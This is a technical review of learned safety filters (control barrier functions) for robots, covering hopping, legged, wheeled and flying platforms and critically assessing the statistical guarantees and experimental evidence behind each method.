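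The learned filter replaces the online simulation with a neural network. Many simulated robots hop in parallel under the current network, the software computes the same adjustment for every state they visit, and the network trains on the adjusted values. The training uses a lopsided penalty called the check loss:

loss = σ × shortfall if the network's output is too low
loss = (1 − σ) × excess if it is too high

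With σ = 0.9, the loss penalizes an output that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best output at a given state covers about 90% of the simulated cases. Compton and colleagues also varied the simulated robot's centre of mass, because they did not know its exact position on the real machine and the hopper is very sensitive to it.

No finite margin is enough in some states, for instance when the robot is already moving too fast towards an obstacle to stop. Compton and colleagues cap the training targets (at 5 in their one-dimensional example) to make them learnable. With the cap, the filter treats these states the same as ones that only need a large margin.

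On hardware, ARCHER had to cross a cluttered floor to a goal:

| Filter | Source of the tightening | Updates of the tightening | Recorded h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | None | Below zero several times |
| Optimised | Simulation during the run | About 5 per second | Never below zero |
| Learned | Network trained beforehand | 100 per second | Never below zero |

The tightening clearly helped, but the case for learning it is weaker, because the optimised and learned versions both kept the robot safe. The optimised filter updated five times a second, too slowly to follow changes within a hop, and Compton and colleagues attribute part of its success to the robustness that any barrier condition has. The learned term did follow these changes, rising while the robot was in the air and falling sharply on contact, when the robot could correct its velocity. A course with moving obstacles or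 tighter gaps might have shown a difference between the two filters.

Nothing bounded the learned term's error. The safety theorem covers the exact s(x), computed for a robot that moves as simulated. The check loss and the varied centre of mass tend to make the network's output more conservative, but they don't limit how far it may fall short on the real robot. With σ below 1, the check loss even allows the output to be too low in some simulated cases.

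A second theorem in the paper gives a way to obtain a verified bound. If the tracking controller settles quickly enough, a constant margin is sufficient, and for a distance barrier that margin must be at least as large as the velocity error that remains after settling. An engineer would have to establish both the settling rate and the remaining error for the physical robot. Compton and colleagues say this is not easy, which is one reason they give for learning the term directly. In one of their simulations, the learned filter avoided the obstacles even though tracking was too slow for the theorem to apply.

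### Quadrupeds

*SHIELD* (2025) applied learned dynamics to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, but other recent tests on legged robots used learning differently. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the AMBER-3M approach because it also corrects the filter with errors recorded on the real robot. In its test, a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped, had to walk along a course 3 m long and 1 m wide, over a wooden ramp that sloped sideways and had slippery plates on it. The safe set was h = 0.5² − y² ≥ 0, where y is the distance in metres from the centre line.

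They fitted no network. They recorded the difference between predicted and actual motion over 5,000 steps on the course, and the filter applied these samples to each candidate command:

average of [h(next) − α·h(now)] ≥ ε + B(1 − p)

h(next) is the value after one step with one recorded disturbance, and the average is taken over all the recorded disturbances. B is the largest value the bracket can take, p is the permitted chance of failing the barrier condition in one step, and ε is an allowance for the finite sample. In this step-by-step version, α lies between 0 and 1, and h must keep at least a fraction α of its value at each step. The reasoning is that a quantity that can never exceed B and has an average close to B can seldom be negative.

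The condition contains a large margin. Mestres and colleagues used p = 0.1 and α = 0.01 in their simulations. Since h cannot exceed 0.25, the filter at those settings must keep the average h above about 0.225, which confines the robot to roughly the middle 30 cm of a one-metre-wide corridor.

On the ramp, the robot consistently slid out of the safe set both without a filter and with a barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. The new filter kept it inside in four of five runs, but so few runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. The guarantee is also weak, because allowing a 10% chance of failure per step guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for the 20 steps of the simulations, and about 4% for the 30 steps that the course would take at 1 m/s with the same settings. The robot did much better than that. Mestres and colleagues found the same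 in simulation and attributed it to conservative conditions.

Their margin is an estimated bound, and the mathematics behind it requires independent samples from a distribution that does not depend on the robot's position or on time. A ramp with loose plates is unlikely to meet that requirement, since a robot that has begun to slide tends to keep sliding. Collecting the data on the test course removes the risk that the disturbances would differ in kind from those recorded, but it also means the result provides little evidence about other ramps.

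*Winning a Won Game* (2026) learns the barrier itself instead of a correction to the dynamics. Its filter modified the commands of an ordinary walking controller so that a Go2 jumped a 25 cm gap, landed and stayed upright. A hand-written h would have to encode which take-offs lead to a safe landing, which is hard to express in a formula. In simulation, the robot rarely completed the jump with filters trained only to avoid failure. With filters trained to reach the far side, it often got across but remained vulnerable to falling afterwards.

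A learned margin can also protect against errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, which correcting the dynamics model does not remove. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) sent a Go2 between two obstacles using only its onboard odometry, which underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They also deliberately added a sideways error of 15 cm. A network supplied the margin. It first learned to copy a worst-case calculation over all positions consistent with a given error range, then trained further in simulated runs that rewarded smaller margins wherever the robot stayed safe.

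The robot collided in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none of ten with the learned one. If the two filters were equally reliable, all three collisions would occur with the standard filter about one time in ten, so the count alone is modest evidence that the learned filter is safer. The recorded paths strengthen that evidence, because the robot hit the first obstacle where the sideways error misplaced it and the second where the odometry had fallen behind. Rober and colleagues state that the learned term has no formal guarantee and may tighten too little away from its training data. It also needs an error range as an input, which they set to cover the drift seen in earlier test runs and the 15 cm error they had added.

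## Bayesian error estimates on ground vehicles and quadrotors

A Bayesian model of the residual produces the kind of error range that Rober and colleagues had to supply by hand. The filter corrects its prediction by adding the model's mean and sets its margin from the model's uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data.

### From an error bar to a margin

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, give the condition in a simple form. They fit one Gaussian process to the residual in each equation of motion. At a state x, these processes return a list of means m(x) and a list of standard deviations σ(x), and the filter enforces

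predicted ḣ + ∇h·m(x) − k·|∇h|·σ(x) ≥ −α·h

where |∇h| contains the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so that every possible error counts against safety, and k is a multiplier. The second term is the correction and the third is the margin. Neither contains the command u, so the filter still solves a quadratic program.

In the first section, the cart with a learned drift of −0.25 m/s stopped exactly at the line with a margin of 0.05 m/s, or two standard deviations of 0.025 m/s each. On floor with little data, the standard deviation might be 0.2 m/s. The margin would then be 0.4 m/s, and the cart would stop 35 cm short. A margin of two standard deviations shrinks as more data are collected, while a constant margin large enough for the unfamiliar floor would make the cart stop 35 cm short everywhere.

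The shrinking margin also gives the robot a way to explore. Wang and colleagues start with a small safe set, send the quadrotor to the most uncertain state inside it, refit the model there and enlarge the set as far as the new margin allows. Their paper is well known for safe learning on quadrotors, but they tested the method only in simulation. The simulated quadrotor weighed 1.4 times the value used in its controller and flew in a constant wind that pushed with a tenth of the force of gravity. It had to stay inside an ellipsoid while flying up and down. Learning raised the permitted vertical speed at the centre of the ellipsoid from about 0.4 to 1.3 m/s, and the quadrotor never left the certified set.

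### What the multiplier should be

A theorem can supply k, at the price of three assumptions. The residual must belong to the family of functions that the kernel generates, somebody must know a limit B on its norm, and the measurement noise must be no larger than the model assumes. One standard version then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − q, that the residual stays within k standard deviations of the mean at every state at once, where

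k = B + √( ln det(I + Σ⁻¹K) + 2 ln(1/q) )

K is the matrix of kernel values among the recorded states and Σ is the noise, as before. The determinant grows as the robot gathers informative data, so the multiplier k rises even while the standard deviation falls. For q = 5%, the last term alone contributes √(2 ln 20), or about 2.4, so with a norm limit B of 1, k is at least 3.4. But engineers cannot currently derive B for a real robot, so in practice they choose k directly.

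In the 2017 method, k is a design parameter that sets the width of the error band in standard deviations. Wang and colleagues give k = 2 for 95.5% confidence and k = 3 for 99.7%, percentages that come from the normal distribution and apply to one state at a time. According to the accompanying lemma, if the condition holds at every state on a grid, the constraint holds at all of them with the same confidence. This does not follow. If the errors at 100 grid points were independent, a band of two standard deviations would contain all of them only about 1% of the time, and a band of three about 76%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the true figures are higher, but the lemma does not account for the number of points.

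Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, start from a chosen probability p of meeting the barrier condition and derive the multiplier from it. When the command appears directly in ḣ, the normal distribution supplies the multiplier. For barriers on position, where the command changes only the acceleration, the condition multiplies uncertain terms together and the result is no longer normal. They then use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance:

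k = √( p / (1 − p) )

This gives 4.4 for a probability of 95% and 9.9 for 99%, compared with 1.6 and 2.3 for a normal distribution. The numbers are larger because the shape of the distribution is unknown. They are still valid only if the model's mean and variance are right, which Dhiman and colleagues assume by treating the robot's dynamics as a random draw from their Gaussian process. Dhiman and colleagues leave the version based on a norm limit to future work.

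Their model also learns how strongly the robot responds to commands, so the margin depends on the command. Suppose the cart's learned drift has a standard deviation of 0.025 m/s and the motor's effect is uncertain by 10%. At the line, with k = 2, the filter must command 0.33 m/s away from the wall instead of 0.30, because a stronger command has a larger possible error. The constraint is no longer linear in u, so the filter has to solve a second-order cone program, which is harder than a quadratic program but still tractable. If the motor's effect is uncertain enough, no command satisfies the constraint. Dhiman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car.

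### A one-fifth-scale car on Mars-like ground

Fan, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems*, avoid the multiplier by treating the model's uncertainty as random noise. Their motivating example was fast Mars rovers that would have to adapt to changing ground without waiting for instructions from Earth. Their controller subtracts the learned mean error from its command, and the filter uses only the learned standard deviation.

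The filter works with a function B that grows without limit towards the edge of the safe set, such as 1/h. It limits the expected rate of change of B:

∇B·(predicted motion) + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²B) ≤ γ(h)

where σ is the uncertainty written as a matrix, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and γ is a function that rises from zero, much like α. The second term comes from the calculus of random processes. Noise pushes the robot towards the edge as often as away from it, but B curves upwards, so a step towards the edge raises B more than an equal step away lowers it. The term charges the filter for that difference.

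For the cart, with B = 1/h and γ(h) = γ·h, the condition becomes

predicted ḣ ≥ −γh³ + σ²/h

The margin is σ²/h, where h is the distance from the line. If σ² is 0.01 m²/s, the margin is 1 cm/s at one metre, 10 cm/s at ten centimetres and 1 m/s at one centimetre. The calculus fixes the factor in front of σ², so nobody has to choose a multiplier. It is still uncertain whether σ is right and whether the motor can deliver the speed.

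From this condition, Fan and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays in the safe set with probability 1. The proof needs several things that a real car does not provide:

- **A perfect mean.** They set the error in the learned mean to zero and rely on σ to cover everything else. They also train the model as if its data points were independent, and acknowledge that this is not a faithful approximation of the random process in the proof.
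- **A known response to commands.** The theory assumes that the effect of steering and throttle on acceleration is known and invertible. On loose sand, the acceleration that a given throttle setting produces is one of the likeliest things to be wrong.
- **Unlimited commands.** The cart's margin grows without bound near the line, and the guarantee depends on this. With any limit on the motor, a run of bad noise can carry the cart across.

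Fan and colleagues include limits on the commands. To keep the optimisation problem solvable, they let the filter relax the barrier condition with a penalty. They state that safety still holds as long as the filter does not need this relaxation, and that otherwise the car slows as much as it can, which may make a collision less severe. "Probability 1" therefore applies to an idealised vehicle, and the method does not estimate the probability that the real one stays safe.

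The evidence comes from simulations and one physical car, and the two cover different claims:

| | Simulation | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Simple car model with added drag and a pull to the right, then a physics simulator | Electric car at one-fifth scale, with a 0.48 m wheelbase |
| Learned model | Gaussian process and two kinds of neural network | Not specified |
| Comparison | Four other controllers, one with a fixed margin | The same task without learning |
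| Tracking error | From 0.52 to about 0.10 in the second minute | Mean from 1.42 to 0.80, maximum from 6.0 to 2.3 |
| Safety | Limits kept with the learned filter and with the fixed margin | One stop in front of an obstacle |

The simulations support using the learned uncertainty. A filter with the uncorrected model broke the limits, and one with a fixed margin respected them but had trouble following the path. The learned filter respected the limits and followed the path. For the first ten seconds, however, the network made no predictions while it gathered data, and σ was set by hand to 1.0. Of the three learned models, the Gaussian process tracked the path slightly better than the others but became too slow beyond about 500 data points.

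The car drove on sand, gravel and rocks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's Mars Yard. It followed figure-eights at 2 m/s, and learning reduced its mean tracking error by 44%. This clearly improved control, but following a figure-eight does not test a barrier. For the safety test, the software created a separate barrier for each point the laser scanner detected, and somebody placed an obstacle in the car's path. The car slowed and stopped, although drift in its position estimate made the obstacle appear to move.

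Fan and colleagues show one such stop but do not report the number of trials or compare the method with a barrier filter that has no learning. A filter using the nominal model might also have stopped the car at that speed. They say the hardware runs were meant to check that the method computes fast enough, and the runs support that. They did not test whether the learned uncertainty prevented a violation on the real car.

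### Wheeled robots and a robot on brushes

The main error for small wheeled robots is uncertainty about how they respond to commands, because their wheels slip and their motors wear. The rover's theory assumes there is no such uncertainty. In *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) account for it and still use a quadratic program. They tested their filter on the Robotarium, a fleet of small robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology that researchers can operate remotely.

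Each robot takes two commands, a forward speed and a turning rate, and its state has three entries, so six numbers describe how commands affect motion. If each number can lie anywhere in an interval, checking every combination of extremes requires 2⁶ = 64 constraints. Emam and colleagues first multiply the intervals by ∇h, which leaves two uncertain numbers, one for each command, so the filter needs only four linear constraints. As with the projected disturbance on the Segway, this works because errors matter only through their effect on h.

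The intervals come from Gaussian processes. One measurement of the robot's motion gives three equations, which cannot determine six unknowns, so Emam and colleagues assume that three of the six errors are zero. A turning command, for example, may not push the robot sideways. For each of the other three, the filter allows

mean ± k_c × standard deviation

where the user chooses k_c. They give k_c = 2 as an example, with a confidence of 95.5%. That is again the figure for a single interval. If the three errors were independent, all three would lie within their intervals about 87% of the time. The bound is an estimated one, with a chosen multiplier.

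Emam and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative without a Gaussian process, which draws a box around more than 99% of the recorded errors. The box is the same size everywhere, so it cannot adapt to a patch of rough floor, but its basis in the data is easy to see. Both versions assume that the error does not change over time, which is an awkward restriction for a method meant for long-term operation, where motors degrade. Emam and colleagues leave changing errors to future work.

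*Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had already addressed changing dynamics on the same testbed. The experiments used a brushbot, a robot that moves across the floor when its two motors shake its two brushes. Its motion depends on the state of the brushes and the floor, and no simulator for it exists. The robot began with no model.

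Their estimator is a kernel adaptive filter. Every 0.3 seconds, it adjusts the model to better fit the last few measurements. It uses kernels, as a Gaussian process does, but returns no uncertainty estimate to multiply. They chose it because a Gaussian process adapts slowly when the robot changes. In a simulation of a quadrotor's vertical motion, they suddenly made each command five times as strong. The quadrotor returned to the safe set with the adaptive model, but approached it slowly with the model based on a Gaussian process. The error bar of a standard Gaussian process also wouldn't widen after such a change, because its variance doesn't depend on the measured values.

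The brushbot had to stay within a square that extended 1.2 units from the centre in each direction. Because it can only go forward, Ohnishi and colleagues made each barrier depend on its heading. For the right-hand edge,

h = 1.2 − x − 0.1·|heading error|

where the heading error is the angle between the robot's direction and the direction straight back into the square. A robot that faces the edge must start turning earlier. The filter allowed h to lose at most a tenth of its value in each step.

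The robot explored at random for 300 seconds, or 1,000 steps, while it learned. It stayed in the square most of the time, but h fell below zero several times before the filter brought it back. These violations are hard to interpret because the heading term can make h negative while the robot is still as much as 0.31 units inside the edge. The software also overrode the barriers whenever it detected a deadlock, and forced the robot to turn inwards. The plot of h does not distinguish violations caused by these overrides from those caused by model error.

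Ohnishi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than those of the earlier methods. They show that the robot returns to the safe set once the model has adapted, but not that it never leaves. Their condition includes a constant margin ρ₁ to cover the remaining prediction error, but their table of brushbot settings gives no value for it. The experiment therefore supports the claim of recovery on a machine that is unusually hard to model. It gives little indication of how large a margin would have prevented the violations, which designers would need to know for a robot that can damage itself at the boundary.

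### Learning the barrier on a Crazyflie

A Gaussian process can also describe the safe set instead of the robot. Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2022), in *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions*, did this with a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadrotor. They assumed that its equations of motion were known and learned h from samples, each of which recorded how safe one position was. A distance sensor could supply such samples. The filter then used

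h_gp(x) = μ(x) − w·σ²(x)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the process and w is a weight.

The uncertainty now concerns where the edge of the safe set lies. The method does not correct the equations of motion, so their full error enters ḣ. The invariance proof covers only the learned safe region, where h_gp is positive. If that region is wrong, the quadrotor can satisfy the filter at every moment and still hit something. A log in which h_gp never falls below zero shows that the quadrotor stayed inside the learned region, but separate evidence is needed to show that the region was correct.

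Unexplored space counts as unsafe by default because, far from any sample, the mean returns to zero and the variance rises to its maximum, which makes h_gp negative. The quadrotor can therefore enlarge its safe set only by taking samples near its edge.

Khan and colleagues chose w = 4 for all three of their scenarios and did not derive it from an error bound. Because the formula subtracts a variance, the number of standard deviations in the margin shrinks with σ. The margin is two standard deviations at σ = 0.5 but only 0.4 of one at σ = 0.1, so it nearly vanishes where samples are dense. Its size relative to μ also depends on the units, because changing the samples from metres to centimetres multiplies μ by 100 and σ² by 10,000.

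A person flew the quadrotor with a joystick while a desktop computer on the ground ran the software. The software stored up to 300 samples, updated the filter 50 times a second and solved the quadratic program in under 5 ms.

In the first scenario, Khan and colleagues generated three maps by assigning random safety values to 200 points in a square 70 cm wide. The resulting safe sets had irregular shapes that would be difficult to write as a formula. The quadrotor stayed inside all three. Since the maps were arbitrary, the experiment tested only whether the filter could enforce a complicated h.

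The second scenario was closer to a real use. The quadrotor began with a single sample at its starting point and had to find its way around two obstacles. The safe set grew during the flight, from 15 samples to 31 and eventually more than 300, and both obstacles ended up outside it. But the software computed the samples from the obstacles' known positions and sizes, with added noise, instead of taking them from a distance sensor. The scenario did not include the errors a real sensor can make, such as missing an obstacle or detecting only part of it.

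The third scenario compared the learned barrier with an ordinary one. The quadrotor had to stay inside a circle with a radius of 35 cm while the filter received noisy positions, at three noise levels with standard deviations of roughly 12 to 20 cm. It never left the circle with the learned barrier, but with the ordinary one it left at every noise level and went further out as the noise increased.

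The learned barrier had two advantages in that comparison. Its formula included the noise level, which Khan and colleagues assumed to be known, and it confined the quadrotor to a smaller region than the circle, while the ordinary barrier had no margin. Khan and colleagues drew the 100 training samples from the ordinary barrier's formula, so the learned version contained no new information about where the circle was. They did not fly an ordinary barrier around a smaller circle, with the radius set by hand or calculated from the same noise level, which might have kept the quadrotor inside just as well.

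## Learned error distributions on a load-carrying quadrotor and a humanoid

The error bar of a Gaussian process describes uncertainty about a residual that has one true value at each state, so it shrinks as data accumulate. But when a quadrotor carries a load on a cable, the load can pull left or right while the quadrotor's own position, tilt and speed are identical, and more measurements of the quadrotor will not remove this variation. A Gaussian process can treat the variation as noise, but the standard version assumes noise of the same size everywhere. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology instead trained networks to generate samples of the residual at each state, and built filters that respond to how widely the samples are spread.

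### The barrier condition in discrete time

These filters limit how much h may change in one control step. If the next state is known exactly, the condition is

h(next) ≥ α·h(now)

Here α is the per-step fraction from the Go2 ramp experiment. Unlike the α in the continuous condition, it makes the robot more cautious as it rises toward 1. At 0, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. For a cart with ten updates a second, the earlier α of 1 per second becomes 0.9, because the cart may use up at most a tenth of its remaining distance in each step.

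With random errors, there may be no command that satisfies this condition for every possible outcome. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give an example in which the noise has a standard deviation of half the safe set's width. Even the best command then leaves the set about three times in ten, at every step. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, had therefore required the condition to hold only on average:

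average of h(next) ≥ α·h(now)

Suppose the cart's drift is drawn at random at every step, either 0.3 m/s towards the wall or 0.3 m/s away from it. The average drift is zero, so the filter doesn't correct for it. If the operator keeps pushing towards the wall, the cart's distance to the line shrinks by a tenth per step, plus or minus 3 cm. After a few seconds the cart wanders around the line with a standard deviation of about 7 cm and is on the wrong side half the time. The average condition slows the approach but cannot keep the cart inside indefinitely. It can still be used to bound the exit probability, which is the chance that h goes negative at any point in the next K steps.

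Mestres and colleagues object that a condition on the average alone can be too conservative when more is known about the errors, and that it cannot be used when the average is unknown. Their Go2 filter instead limits the risk of each step. The humanoid filter described below keeps the condition on the average but sets α to meet a risk level over several steps.

### Two bounds on the exit probability

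The older bound requires that h never exceed some value M. Let W = M/α^K − h/α^k after k steps. W is never negative, and under the average condition it does not rise on average. Ville's inequality limits such a quantity in the way a fair game limits a gambler who cannot borrow: someone who starts with one coin has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten. A negative h would push W above M/α^K, so

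exit probability ≤ 1 − (h₀/M)·α^K

where h₀ is the value at the start. If the cart starts two metres from the line, in a room that allows no greater distance, the bound after one second is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The true probability is zero, because ten random steps of 3 cm could not carry the cart to the line even if they all pointed the same way.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames replaced Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which needs two more limits. One is D, the furthest that h can fall short of its average in a single step, and the other is V, the largest variance of h in a single step. With r = α^K·h₀/D and s = K·V/D²,

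exit probability ≤ e^r · (s/(r + s))^(r + s)

For the cart's first second, this is less than one in ten million. After ten seconds both bounds are practically 1, which is correct because the cart is wandering around the line by then. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is tighter over a range of settings, though it was still conservative in their simulations.

### ORIO and the quadrotor

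*Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, 2023) presents ORIO (Online Risk-Informed Optimization), a filter that combines the average condition with a learned distribution. Its network is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. An encoder compresses a state and the residual recorded there into a few numbers called a code, which can represent whatever the state leaves out, such as the position of the load. A decoder turns the state and the code into a bell curve for the residual. The third part learns which codes are likely at each state. In flight, the residual is not yet known, so the software draws 200 likely codes, obtains a bell curve from each, and averages the curves.

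The filter uses only the mean and the total variance of this mixture:

h(predicted next state + mean residual) − ½·λ·(total variance) ≥ α·h(now)

Here λ bounds how sharply h curves. Like the curvature term in the filter on the one-fifth-scale car, the variance term accounts for how scatter affects a curved function. If h were a straight line, as it is for the cart, λ would be zero and the scatter would not affect the command. The filter uses only the mean and variance of the errors, so it gives the same command for a load that swings to either side as for a single broad spread of errors with the same mean and variance. A simpler network could output those two quantities directly, but Cosner and colleagues did not test one. They did compare the autoencoder on a toy problem with a diffusion model, another kind of generative network, which was about as accurate and nearly a hundred times slower.

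The quadrotor had to avoid the floor and the ceiling. Its h is an ellipse in height and vertical speed, much like the Segway's, with a penalty for tilting. Cosner and colleagues prove that the filter can always find a command if the learned corrections are small enough, but the proof assumes unlimited thrust and turning rates.

They compared ORIO with filters that had less information. One used a plain neural network with no margin. Another used one mean and one variance, computed from all the data and applied everywhere. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, his doctoral thesis, reports the simulated violation rates alongside the hardware results:

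| Filter | Simulation, share of 100 flights with h < 0 | Drop test on hardware | Slung load on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 56% | Unsafe almost at once | Not flown |
| Plain network | 69% | h stayed positive | Violations |
| Constant mean and variance | 0% | h stayed positive | Not flown |
| ORIO | 11% | h stayed positive | No violations |
| True mean and variance | 32% | Not possible | Not possible |

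In the simulation, the residual had a mean of zero and a scatter that grew near the floor. The plain network could therefore learn only noise, and it did worse than no correction. Even with a filter given the exact mean and variance (last row), the quadrotor left the safe set in about a third of two-second flights, because the average condition permits this. ORIO did better than that filter, probably because its network overestimated the scatter. This error happened to increase safety, so the low violation rate is not evidence of an accurate distribution. The constant margin was the safest and most conservative.

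The exit bound for these flights is nearly uninformative. Two seconds at 333 steps a second is K = 666 steps. With α = 0.9975, α^K is 0.19, so the bound is at least 81% even from the safest starting state. Cosner and colleagues report a bound of 82% and an observed exit rate of 11%. They attribute part of the gap to the small scatter along most of the flight, which the bound does not account for.

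### Drops and slung-load flights

The real quadrotor's onboard Nvidia TX2 computer ran the network 100 times a second and solved the filter's optimisation problem 300 times a second. A motion-capture system supplied the position. The training data came from about two minutes of flight under a human pilot.

In the drop test, the main controller commanded nothing, so the quadrotor fell from a hover at about two metres and the filter had to stop the fall. Cosner and colleagues ran at least 50 drops with each of four filters. The nominal filter failed because its model of thrust and ground effects was wrong. The other three kept h positive and settled well away from the boundary, and ORIO behaved almost exactly like the plain network. Without a load, the residual varies little at a given state, so a single learned value per state is enough.

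For the second test, Cosner and colleagues hung a 0.55 kg load from a flexible cable and dropped the quadrotor while it was moving sideways. The load sometimes swung out to nearly 90 degrees. The filter had no measurement of the load's position and no information about its mass, but they used the cable's length to define an h that would keep the load off the floor. ORIO had no violations. The plain network had some, but the paper does not give the number.

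The published curves average 14 flights. If ORIO flew all 14, a record of no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. The choice of comparison is a larger limitation. The constant-variance filter had been safe in simulation and in the drops, but it was not flown with the load. The test therefore shows that a filter needs some margin for scatter when the load is swinging, but not that the margin has to be learned or vary with the state. The paper also does not report how much more room a constant margin would have taken up.

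The exit bound did not set the margin either. According to Cosner, α = 0.995 was "heuristically chosen" for these flights. The paper does not state a horizon for them, but if the optimisation problem is solved once per step, the bound is at least 78% after one second and 95% after two.

### SHIELD and the Unitree G1

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall, weighing about 40 kg, with 23 motorised joints. Their filter adjusts only the velocity command sent to an existing walking controller. Its nominal model treats the robot as a point with a heading that moves exactly as commanded, so the residual is the difference between the commanded and the actual motion. ARCHER's filter used a similar model, but its learned term came from simulation, while *SHIELD*'s came from the real robot. The researchers recorded about six minutes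 of walking without obstacles for each of two controllers, the manufacturer's own and one they had trained by reinforcement learning.

The network has two uses. The software first subtracts the mean residual from the command, which made the robot follow the requested velocities more closely. The filter then applies the average condition to

h = λ(1 − e^(−γ·distance))

where the distance is to the nearest obstacle, and λ and γ are positive constants. This function levels off far from obstacles. The variance term counts only scatter towards or away from the nearest obstacle, for the same reason that the Segway's filter could ignore errors that do not change h.

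The designer chooses a risk level P instead of α. Every K steps, the software finds the α for which Freedman's bound over the next K steps equals P. When h is zero, r is zero too and the bound is 1 for every α, so no α meets a small P close enough to an obstacle.

To bound the risk over a longer run, Yang and colleagues add up the risks of the successive windows. They simulated a point robot among random obstacles for 2,000 steps with K = 10, which makes 200 windows. The sum is below 100% only if P is less than 0.5%. If P is 1%, the sum is 200%, which places no limit on the risk.

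The paper reports that violations in 100 simulated runs stayed well below the target, and that a higher P let the robot travel further but also led to more violations. However, the reported violation rate is the share of all time steps with h below zero, while P is the chance that a window of ten steps contains any violation. Because a single violating step makes a whole window fail, the share of steps can understate the share of failed windows by up to a factor of ten.

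The indoor tests used fixed obstacles, which the robot detected with its own laser scanner. The software treated each as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m and kept the robot's centre of mass a further 0.38 m away. A path planner supplied the route, and success meant walking past without contact:

| Controller | Reported outcome indoors |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | Did not fully clear the obstacle |
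| Barrier filter without learning | Collided, or took almost twice as long, depending on its setting |
| SHIELD | Passed without contact |

Yang and colleagues report similar behaviour with several obstacles, although their theorem covers only one. Outdoors, a person with a joystick either steered the robot straight at pedestrians or left it standing until somebody came too close, and the filter moved the robot out of the way.

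The paper does not report the number of trials or contacts for any of these tests, or the values of P or K for the robot, so readers cannot evaluate the exit bound for them. Cosner, a co-author, writes in his thesis that the bound "is not well-calibrated for this scenario" and works best as a tuning parameter. The comparison supports the narrower claim that a single fixed α was either too bold or too slow for this robot, while SHIELD, which combines a correction from a learned distribution with an adjustable α, avoided both problems. Because SHIELD introduced the two changes together, the indoor results do not show how much each one helped.

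### From the samples to the robot

All of these guarantees apply only if the robot's errors follow the distribution used in the filter. Cosner states in a footnote that ORIO's guarantee requires the network to model the disturbances perfectly, and leaves analysis of the network's accuracy to future work. Neither paper compares the network's samples with held-out residuals from the real robot, which would test that accuracy directly.

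Badly modelled tails affect the two systems differently. Ville's bound depends on the average of h, so a rare violent jerk that is missing from two minutes of data matters only to the extent that it shifts that average. Freedman's bound also holds for any distribution that satisfies the average condition and the limits D and V. For the G1, Yang and colleagues set D to twice the change in h over one footstep. That is generous, because the filter runs every 10 ms and even a falling robot moves only a few centimetres in that time. V is less well justified. The text sets it to the largest value in the experimental data, while the printed algorithm takes it from the network. Neither choice covers a disturbance that never occurred during the recording.

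The average itself is harder to get right, because errors persist. Suppose the cart's drift is 0.3 m/s towards the wall throughout half the runs and 0.3 m/s away from it throughout the others. A network that receives only the cart's position can learn this distribution perfectly and output an average of zero, but the cart will still end up 30 cm past the line in half the runs. The error from a swinging load also persists over short periods, since a load that is pulling down now will still be pulling down a hundredth of a second later. ORIO's network receives only the quadrotor's current state, so even a perfect fit would not give the right average for the flight in progress. The variance term gives some protection, but the theorem does not cover this case.

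SHIELD's network also receives the previous few states and commands. Yang and colleagues say this greatly improved its accuracy on the humanoid, but they give no figures. On the robot, the software updated the network's estimate only 0.83 times a second, so the filter used each estimate for about 120 steps.

The filter can also take the robot to states that the data do not contain. ORIO used pilot-flown data for free falls too, and the only evidence that the data were adequate is that the quadrotor stayed safe. On the G1, the network receives the unfiltered command. No filter was active during the recordings, so the robot always tried to carry out that command. When the filter later stops the robot in front of a pedestrian, the network may still be receiving a command to walk forwards, a combination of command and motion that obstacle-free walking would rarely have produced. The model also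 leaves out the pedestrian's movement, because the filter predicts the next h as if every obstacle stood still.

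## Small quadrotors that learn in wind during flight

SHIELD and ORIO learned from data recorded before deployment, so neither could learn about a disturbance that first appeared during the run, as wind often does. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) let a quadrotor learn the effect of wind while flying through it. *Neural Barriers* (October 2026), by largely the same team, added an error bound that also updates in flight. Both systems flew on the 38 g Crazyflie 2.1. A laptop on the ground did the computing, and a motion-capture system supplied the position.

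### A network inside the equations of motion

The nominal model treats the quadrotor as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded. A real quadrotor must tilt before accelerating sideways, and wind also accelerates it. A neural network uses the quadrotor's position and velocity to estimate the resulting difference between actual and commanded acceleration. The command is not an input to the network, so the network cannot represent errors that depend on the command, such as the lag while the quadrotor tilts.

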